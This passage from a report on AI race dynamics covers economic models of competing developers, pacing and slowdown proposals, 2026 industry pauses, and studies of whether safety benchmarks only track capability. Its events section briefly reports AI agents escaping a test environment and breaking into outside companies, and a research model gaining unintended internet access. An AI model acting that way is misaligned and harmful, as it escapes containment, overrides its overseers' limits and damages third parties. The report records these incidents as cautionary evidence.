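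A much simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. An industry has 100 units of resources, divided equally among its firms. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. Each unit the winner has spent on safety adds 2 percentage points to the chance that its AI is safe. A safe AI is worth 100 to its maker and nothing to the other firms, while every firm loses 100 in a disaster, whoever causes it. In equilibrium, the firms behave as follows.

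| Number of firms | Each firm's spending on speed | Each firm's spending on safety | Chance that the winner's AI is safe | Average value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 80% | +60 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 18.2 | 36% | −27 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 29% | −43 |

Total spending on speed rises from 20 units with two firms to about 29 with five. With more firms, each has more rivals to take the prize from, and its safety spending is less likely to matter.

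The critical number of firms in this example is three. With four, winning has a negative expected value, and all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. They race anyway because each would do even worse if an equally risky rival won. A firm loses 27 on average if it wins and 64 if a rival wins, because it then faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms in their fuller model. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, this may explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", where competition forces firms to invest as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

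In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because firms have enough to pursue both speed and safety. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with two or three developers, though it may improve it in a crowded one.

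A newcomer that brings its own resources adds less risk than one that draws on the existing pool. In the simple example, splitting the 100 units among five firms instead of four raises the chance of disaster from 64% to 71%, mostly because each firm's safety budget shrinks. If the fifth firm instead brings 25 new units, the chance rises by less than one percentage point. Real newcomers usually do some of both, because they may raise new money but also hire researchers and buy chips that other developers wanted.

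### A cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project could make an AI race safer in some circumstances. UChicago Harris explains that such a project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.

The second effect also appears in the simple example. Suppose a government uses new money to add a project to the four-firm race. The project spends 5 units on speed and wins about 19% of the time, and its AI would be safe 90% of the time. Each private firm moves about a fifth of its speed spending to safety, because losing to a safe project is less bad than losing to a dangerous one. The chance of disaster falls from 64% to 51%.

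A public project that put no effort into speed could never win, and in this example it would have no effect. To help, a public project would have to be fast enough to compete seriously and restrained enough to stay safer than the others. That may be difficult for a government that also wants to beat another country.

### Why a third competitor might help

One of those three economists, Polborn (2025), had earlier found almost the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that paper's model, two competitors were the worst case, and adding more made developers less reckless. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions give it a better chance of winning, but if any developer loosens them past some unknown threshold, everybody suffers a catastrophe.

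Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and a small advantage is very likely to decide the race. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 39% with three and 32% with five. If small advantages matter much less, the chance is 6.7% with two developers and 4.5% with five. A single developer would have no reason to take the risk.

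Polborn's result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because the models make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winning team's recklessness can cause it, so each team has less reason to be careful as the field grows. In Polborn's, anyone's recklessness can kill everyone, so it remains dangerous to every developer, however many there are. Recklessness also becomes less useful as the field grows, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat many competitors.

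This is only modest encouragement for a safety-focused newcomer. The most reckless developer alone determines how far everyone can hold back, and the others match its recklessness because being more careful would lower their chance of winning without making anyone safer. The percentages also assume that developers settle on the safest equilibrium available, but complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since one developer's restraint achieves nothing if the others show none.

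However, extra competitors can increase the risk even when they all share the danger. In Gan's model, which also assumes that any laboratory could cause a catastrophe for all of them, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. In the main version of the model, each laboratory's speed adds a smaller share of the industry's total danger as the number of laboratories grows, so each has less reason to slow down. With two laboratories, each accepts another month's delay only if it removes at least 5% of the danger. That threshold rises to 8.3% with three laboratories and 10.6% with four.

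Gan assumed the 75% figure, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the value of a head start until three laboratories would spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. The model's only result is what changes when the number of laboratories differs from three. In another version, Gan kept the danger from each laboratory constant as others joined. The laboratories sometimes slowed down as their number grew, but the total risk still rose in every case from one laboratory to five.

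### When helping the careful developer backfires

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found cases in which helping the less careful of two AI developers would be safer than helping the more careful one. This matters to donors who accept that competition is dangerous but still want to help the most careful competitor. Developers in the model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and the help consists of letting one of them buy it at half price.

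In one comparison, the careful developer expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to offset those cuts. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy, it gains a lead that lets it spend more on safety. The careful developer falls behind, but sacrifices less safety to catch up than its rival would. Over a wide range of assumptions, subsidising the less careful developer gave the better result.

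The answer can change when "careful" means believing that safety is hard. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to help the careful one. But if their beliefs differ only somewhat, helping the careful one often makes things worse. A large enough subsidy to either developer makes disaster very unlikely, because the other can no longer compete and the winner has plenty of resources left for safety.

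Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, but didn't prove them in general. In the model, both developers want to win, and care about safety mainly because they would lose the prize and more in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that the argument doesn't apply to a developer that cares purely about safety. Still, many donors to safety-focused developers could afford only a moderate donation, which can turn a distant rival into a close one without giving it a secure lead.

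*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies release an AI whose safety is uncertain. Each of two firms can release its AI immediately or test it privately first. An early release wins more customers, but it may cause serious harm. It also reveals whether the technology is safe, and because the firms' systems are similar, each firm learns something from the other's release.

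Competition can make both firms release too early, even when they would earn more together by waiting. It can also make both wait when they would earn more together if one released early. Suppose an early release would lose its maker 2 million, while the information it revealed would be worth 1.5 million to each firm. The two firms together would gain 1 million, but the one that released would lose 0.5 million, so each would rather the other went first. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, meaning that too few firms enter the market early.

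They found that, for a given first-mover advantage, two firms release too early when the technology is fairly likely to be safe. When it is more dangerous, each firm waits too long for the other to go first. When it is more dangerous still, neither releases early, which is also what would earn them the most together.

Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw its product after one period and prevent any further damage. Their finding about excessive waiting is therefore little help with an AI that escapes human control on its first release.

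### How people behaved in an AI race

Direct evidence about real developers is limited. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that delay releases for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on whether these work in the long run.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested part of the theory on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

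The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

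The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of the player choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8.

The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was that a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

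Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when a third joins. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone. But if developers copy what they see their rivals do, as the players did, a newcomer that visibly cuts corners could do more damage than its own chance of winning suggests.

### Language models in the same race

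In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Individual people differed from one another much more than repeated runs of most of the models did.

They also ran races with three to five players and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect. Falling behind had no consistent effect either. With no personality specified, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

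It isn't clear that the models were keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the models in the main comparison. The study's results are better evidence of how these models respond to these prompts than of how companies would behave in a race.

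### A newcomer that won't cut corners

In most of these models, the newcomer is no different from the existing competitors. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and the same range of abilities, and Gan has every laboratory spend 5% of its computing power on safety. Their results show what happens when another ordinary developer joins the race, but a safety-focused founder proposes to add one that takes more care than the others.

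A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this matters. In a race between two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, where neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of disaster is 50%. An ordinary third team would raise it to 67%. The changed model assumes instead that the third team always takes complete precautions.

Let *s* be the safety level of each of the original two teams. The careful team wins only if it is more capable than both of them by more than 1 − *s*, which happens with probability *s*³/3. Each of the original two therefore wins with probability (1 − *s*³/3)/2. By the same reasoning as before, they choose a safety level equal to that probability, which gives *s* = 0.48.

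The careful team wins 3.7% of the time, and its presence raises its rivals' failure rate from 50% to 51.9%. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving the total risk at 49.9%. With *μ* = 1.5, adding the careful team raises the total risk from 25% to 31%, even though its own AI would never cause a disaster.

The reason is enmity. At *e* = 1, the original teams consider a perfectly safe AI from the newcomer as bad as a disaster, so they cut safety to stop it from winning. If they still felt this way about each other but were as happy with the careful newcomer's success as with their own, then with *μ* back at 1 they would raise their safety to 0.68, and the total risk would fall from 50% to 29%. The risk would fall because they would no longer cut safety to beat the newcomer, even though the newcomer itself would be no safer than before.

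The danger also depends on what the rivals know about each other. When every team's capability is public, a newcomer just behind the leader forces the leader to cut safety only if the newcomer might cut safety too. If the leader is sure the newcomer won't, it can ignore the newcomer and worry about the next team instead. The newcomer's caution therefore has to be real, visible and believable.

These models also leave out the help that a newcomer can give its rivals by sharing safety results.

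How much rivals mind losing to a careful newcomer probably depends on what it would do if it won. They have strong reason to mind if it is a company that wants their customers and investors, but less if it is a nonprofit or public project that promises to share a safe AI and they believe the promise.

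## Can one cautious developer get the others to slow down?

A common argument for having a safety-focused developer among the companies with the most capable AI systems is that if it slows down, its rivals feel less pressure and can slow down too. Models in which each developer chooses a level of caution only once are of little use for assessing this argument, because it depends on how the others respond after they see one slow down. Economists published several models of these responses in 2026. In the same year, the leading companies began to discuss pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety research and institutions can keep up.

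### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual description of the race, in which everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination problem, the two sides would prefer that neither raced. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by racing whatever the other does, while in a coordination problem each wants to race only if the other does.

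The level of danger can turn one into the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two developers can each build AGI or pause. If both build, they are equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI matters. A developer values its own safe AI at +1, its rival's safe AI at −1, a disaster at −4, and a world where nobody builds AGI at 0. Its average payoffs are as follows.

| Chance that the first AI causes a disaster | Both pause | It builds, rival pauses | Both build | It pauses, rival builds |
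|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.9 |

If the risk of disaster is 10%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer does better by building whether or not its rival pauses. If the risk is 30%, it is a coordination problem, because a developer does better by pausing when its rival pauses. The threshold between the two is 20% if a disaster is four times as bad as winning is good, as assumed here, and would be 5% if it were 19 times as bad.

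A developer that pauses alone does worst in both rows, so the risk of defeat doesn't show which kind of race this is. That depends on what a developer would do if it were sure its rivals had stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Both men were describing a coordination problem, but their answers are weak evidence that the race is one. The answers committed them to nothing, and somebody who planned to race ahead during a pause would have had reason to say the same.

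In a prisoner's dilemma, a cautious developer can't change its rivals' behaviour by pausing. It has to change what they stand to gain, for instance by supporting a binding rule or by finding evidence that the danger is greater than they think. In a coordination problem, its rivals would prefer to stop if it did, so it only has to convince them that it will. But developers may disagree about which situation they are in. If one puts the chance of disaster at 10% and another puts it at 30%, the first will build whatever the second does, and the second, expecting this, will build as well.

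### What a rival does after one firm stops

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology, each at the same speed until it stops, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits lasts until both have stopped.

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other can see this. The second firm will continue as long as another month of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that month. It would accept a 1% risk of losing everything for a lasting 2% rise in profits, but not a 3% risk. If the risk grows as the technology advances, the second firm will eventually prefer to stop too.

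After that point, one firm's restraint spreads to the other. Each firm knows that if it stops, the other will notice and follow, so in every equilibrium both have stopped by then. Before that point, if one firm stops, the other carries on. Because the other firm considers only its own profits and not everyone else's lives, that point may come far too late for the rest of the world.

One developer can still reduce the risk by stopping early, because a rival that is already far ahead may gain less from extending its lead. For one set of values, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two firms at the same stage of development would both stop after 3.5 units of development, with a 78% chance of disaster before then. If one firm never started, the other would stop after 1.9 units, and the chance of disaster would be 44%. A firm that wanted only profit wouldn't stay out of the race, but a safety-focused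 developer might.

This is the most encouraging result for the claim that restraint spreads, but it depends on there being only two firms. A third firm close behind the leader would restore most of the leader's reason to keep going. The result also does not hold in another of the paper's examples, where progress raises a firm's profits by the same percentage however far behind its rival is.

### Slow detection and the three zones of trust

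All this assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that it finds out only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the rival's work still risks a disaster for both. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, so endless racing, which makes a disaster certain, becomes an equilibrium. The firms might still stop together, but neither can make that happen alone.

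In one of the paper's examples, a continuing race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. Endless racing is then stable only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average to arrive, so detection would have to be extremely slow to cause endless racing by itself. When detection is faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather the other stopped first, so they go somewhat too far while they wait.

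Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might never stop, and this doubt about the rival is more damaging. With the same numbers and an average detection time of two units, their formulas give three zones.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may all stop at once, or they may all race until disaster |
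| Above 17% | Endless racing between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust rises |

In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a willing rival to stop at the same time, but it won't stop first. One cautious developer can't start a slowdown there by setting an example, though it might help arrange a date for both to stop. In the top zone, a firm can benefit from stopping first. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

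The percentages are low because this hypothetical technology is so dangerous that even a small chance of ending the race is worth a lot. Fudenberg and Koh call a rival that never stops "crazy", but a firm is more likely to face one than that word might suggest, because a sane developer that thinks the danger isn't real would also never stop.

Faster detection doesn't always help. If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is about 8%, willing firms can stop together as long as detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Below about 0.6 units, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first doesn't have to wait long for a willing rival to follow.

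### Keeping pace with safety

Most advocates of pacing want less than a permanent stop. In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed whenever they like, from a full pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the level of AI that researchers and institutions can handle, rises steadily, and there is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm is above it. Pacing in this model means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

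The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Suppose each unit of progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and the safety threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur, so with a hazard of 1, the average wait for a disaster is one unit of time. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, there are again three cases.

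| Hazard above the safety threshold | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or joint pacing |
| Above 1 | Joint pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower limit is 0.5, the amount racing adds to each firm's profit growth when both race. Each firm advances half a unit faster than if both paced, and its profits grow at a net rate of 1 per unit of progress. If the hazard is smaller than 0.5, both firms would rather both race than both pace. The upper limit is 1, the amount a firm gains by racing while the other paces. Its rival doesn't speed up, so the firm gains the full rate of 2 per unit on its extra half unit of progress.

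In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing together, but neither can count on the other to follow if it slows down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A developer that cares about more than profit could easily accept that loss, but the period of safety would be short, because the race resumes once the rival catches up.

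Joint pacing works in the middle range because each firm would race if the other did. If a firm promised to pace whatever happened, its rival would do better by racing. Under the paper's formulas, racing against such a firm is worth about 4% more than pacing alongside it, at a constant hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate used in the paper's examples. This is a problem for a safety-focused developer, whose supporters may want an unconditional promise. Unless the danger is above the upper limit, the developer's restraint has to depend on its rivals' restraint, and they have to believe that it would race if they did.

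A rival that doesn't slow down at once may still be cooperating. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind continues at full speed until it draws level, then slows down. But if the frontier is already too far above the safety threshold, the firms keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's AI only once it is in use. If that delay is six months and the safety threshold rises at half the firms' full speed, a firm that cheats can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

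A cautious developer might do more to slow its rivals by speeding up safety than by slowing itself. If the safety threshold rises at 0.8 of top speed instead of 0.5, the firms give up less growth by pacing, and the two limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.45, this change makes joint pacing stable and constant racing unstable, whereas racing was previously the only stable outcome.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

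Neither of these models gives realistic odds. Gan tried to get closer to realistic odds for three laboratories during a takeoff, the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, with each laboratory putting half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety.

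| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race, with 5% spent on safety | 75.0% |
| All three race, with 25% spent on safety | 53.6% |
| All three adopt the best common speed, with 5% spent on safety | 5.8% |
| All three adopt the best common speed, with 25% spent on safety | 4.1% |
| As with 5% on safety, but the rule may delay the end of takeoff by at most a year | 47% |
| One adopts the best common speed and the other two respond | 57% |

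Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety helps less than it might, because the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, the most the rule allows. Coordinating on speed helps far more, with or without the extra safety work.

But the best common speed is very slow. With 5% spent on safety, laboratories would put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, and the takeoff would last 69 months. If the rule could lengthen the takeoff by only a year, the risk would still be 47%. That figure is probably the better guide to what a politically realistic agreement would achieve in this scenario, and it is not much lower than the risk with extra safety spending and no speed limit.

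These numbers compare policies within one imagined scenario, and the 75% is an assumption. When Gan started from 25% instead, the best common speed lowered the risk to 3.8%, so there was much less to gain. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, that each laboratory keeps the same division of computing power throughout, and that there are no foreign competitors. Most importantly, it assumes that safety researchers learn a good deal from each extra month, because if they learned nothing, going slowly would only prolong the danger.

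When one laboratory alone slows to the best common speed, the others cut their capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. Most of that drop comes directly from the cautious laboratory's own slowdown. Each laboratory causes a third of the danger in this model, and the cautious one removes nearly all of its own third by slowing down. That would lower the risk to about 61% even if its rivals ignored it, so their response accounts for only the other 4 percentage points.

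The others respond weakly because their own incentives have hardly changed. Each still bears only part of the danger that its speed adds to the industry, but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. A racing laboratory will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by 33 times as much as a shared rule would require. If all three signed a voluntary pledge, the same incentives would lead them to break it, since each would gain by speeding up again. Rivals may even speed up when one laboratory slows down slightly. With three laboratories, this happens if the prize for winning is worth less than three times what each would have without it. With four, it happens if the prize is worth less than eight times that amount.

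### The proposals and pauses of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic said developers and governments should have a way to slow or pause frontier AI together. Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, warned that AI might soon design its own successors. They did not offer to have Anthropic slow down first. Quartz reported that they thought a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. They said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

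Anthropic was therefore asking for the conditions a slowdown needs, according to the models, while declining to test whether others would follow its own restraint. It had also become harder to trust on this point. It had earlier pledged to halt development if conditions became dangerous, then retreated from that pledge, partly, it said, because governments now cared more about national competitiveness. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the call came days after the company filed to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. Fudan is in Shanghai, and Chinese developers are among those who would have to believe an American slowdown was genuine.

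In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

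The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so concern had spread beyond one safety-focused company, though not evenly. A count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was missing. In a model where one developer determined to race can keep all the others racing, xAI's absence matters more than another hundred signatures from Anthropic would.

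On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that the company had stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September.

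Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies with the same access as employees, and that those companies agree, with help from democratic governments, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. He also proposed that the United States seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought the easiest of these agreements to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, and the hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei argued that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

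Anthropic committed to the plan's first step, opening itself to inspection, without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer's example spreading to another. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* that Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the plan in general terms, though Hassabis said the details still needed work. But OpenAI followed Anthropic only in accepting inspection, which is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind. Inspection could make a later slowdown easier to sustain, provided rivals learn what the evaluators see.

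OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped again, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On September 29, during that pause, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to audits and other safety controls, but Gan notes that it is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

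No rival is publicly known to have slowed its training in response to OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI paused after its own systems had gone wrong and restarted once it had new safeguards. It was not responding to restraint by Anthropic, which hadn't paused. The US government did more than any competitor to hold companies back that summer. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. Those orders restricted the use of finished models but did not limit research on the next ones.

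Companies don't publish their training schedules, so a rival could have slowed down quietly. An 11-day pause is also a poor test, because competitors would barely have had time to hear of it and decide what to do before it ended. A real test would require a leading developer to slow down for many months, let others verify it, and say what it would do if its rivals kept racing. No leading developer had done this by early December 2026.

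## When does more safety research lower the total risk?

Slowing AI development is worth much more if people use the extra time to make AI safer. Safety research should usually help with that, as advocates of a slowdown assume, but even a genuine safety result can leave the world no safer or make it more dangerous, regardless of who did the research.

A rough formula shows how:

total risk ≈ hazard per unit of progress × units of progress.

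A unit of progress is a fixed step in what AI can do, and the hazard is the chance that this step causes a catastrophe. Safety research aims to lower the hazard, but it may also add to progress, either because the same result makes AI more capable (capability spillover) or because developers feel safe enough to take more risk (risk compensation). If a result cuts the hazard by 10%, total risk falls as long as progress grows by less than about 11%. If AI will eventually reach the same level anyway, spillover adds no extra steps, but it leaves less time to prepare for each one.

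### Measuring capability spillover

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed that safety researchers test how each new method affects both a safety goal and general capability. For an image classifier, the safety goal might be noticing pictures unlike any it has seen, and the capability might be accuracy on ordinary pictures. A method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability, making AI safer than ordinary progress would have.

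In their data, more accurate classifiers usually also had better safety scores, which measured how well they detected unusual images. Someone who built a more accurate classifier and reported only its better safety score would therefore have added nothing to safety beyond what greater accuracy usually brings. Other methods raised the safety score with hardly any change in accuracy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika thought some popular safety goals would fail this test. Training a model to satisfy its users makes it more capable, because users prefer clever assistants. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, which every developer wants anyway. They advised researchers to work on honesty and on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

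Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that everybody else is already advancing capabilities. Others say that a team with pure motives should race to build powerful AI first, which was roughly the original argument for Friendly AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and thought that more safety research might be a better use of the money even if one could.

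The test favors methods with no spillover, but these lack the commercial appeal that helped reinforcement learning from human feedback spread. The test also can't detect spillover that appears years later, which is why some researchers prefer to keep their results secret. Still, measuring the immediate effect is better than trusting a researcher's description of the work.

### What "Safetywashing" found

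Two years later, both men helped check whether standard safety benchmarks measured anything separate from capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected 26 chat models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

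A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
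| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around a model's refusals | −31% |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its "safety" scores rise, and advertise the result as safety progress, which they called safetywashing. They thought researchers applying for grants faced a similar temptation.

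How a property is measured can matter as much as which property is measured. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another calibration measure, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy, had a correlation of only 20%.

These figures show which safety scores rise as models become more capable, but they don't directly measure how much capability the safety work itself adds. If a property improves automatically in larger models, research on it may be unnecessary without being harmful. The negative correlations are more useful to a donor because they show which problems get worse if nobody works on them.

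### Later evidence on safety and scale

Newer studies give mixed results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that as models grow, calibration improves, some other safety properties get worse, and many change little or show mixed trends. Whether a property improves or worsens often depends on how researchers measure it, and most studies compare only two to five model sizes or mix models from different families.

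The relationship between model size and sycophancy reversed between two generations of Google's Gemini. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, scoring 1.94 against 1.71, where higher is worse. In the next generation, the larger models were slightly less sycophantic than the smaller ones, at 1.46 against 1.53. Google may have changed its training, but the study couldn't confirm that.

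Other tests found almost no relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives, found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but lowered the score for avoiding harm by 0.09.

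*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons for caution about all such correlations. In one benchmark, a model has to decide whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the score counted performance on both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when it counted only how often the model recognised safe ones. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

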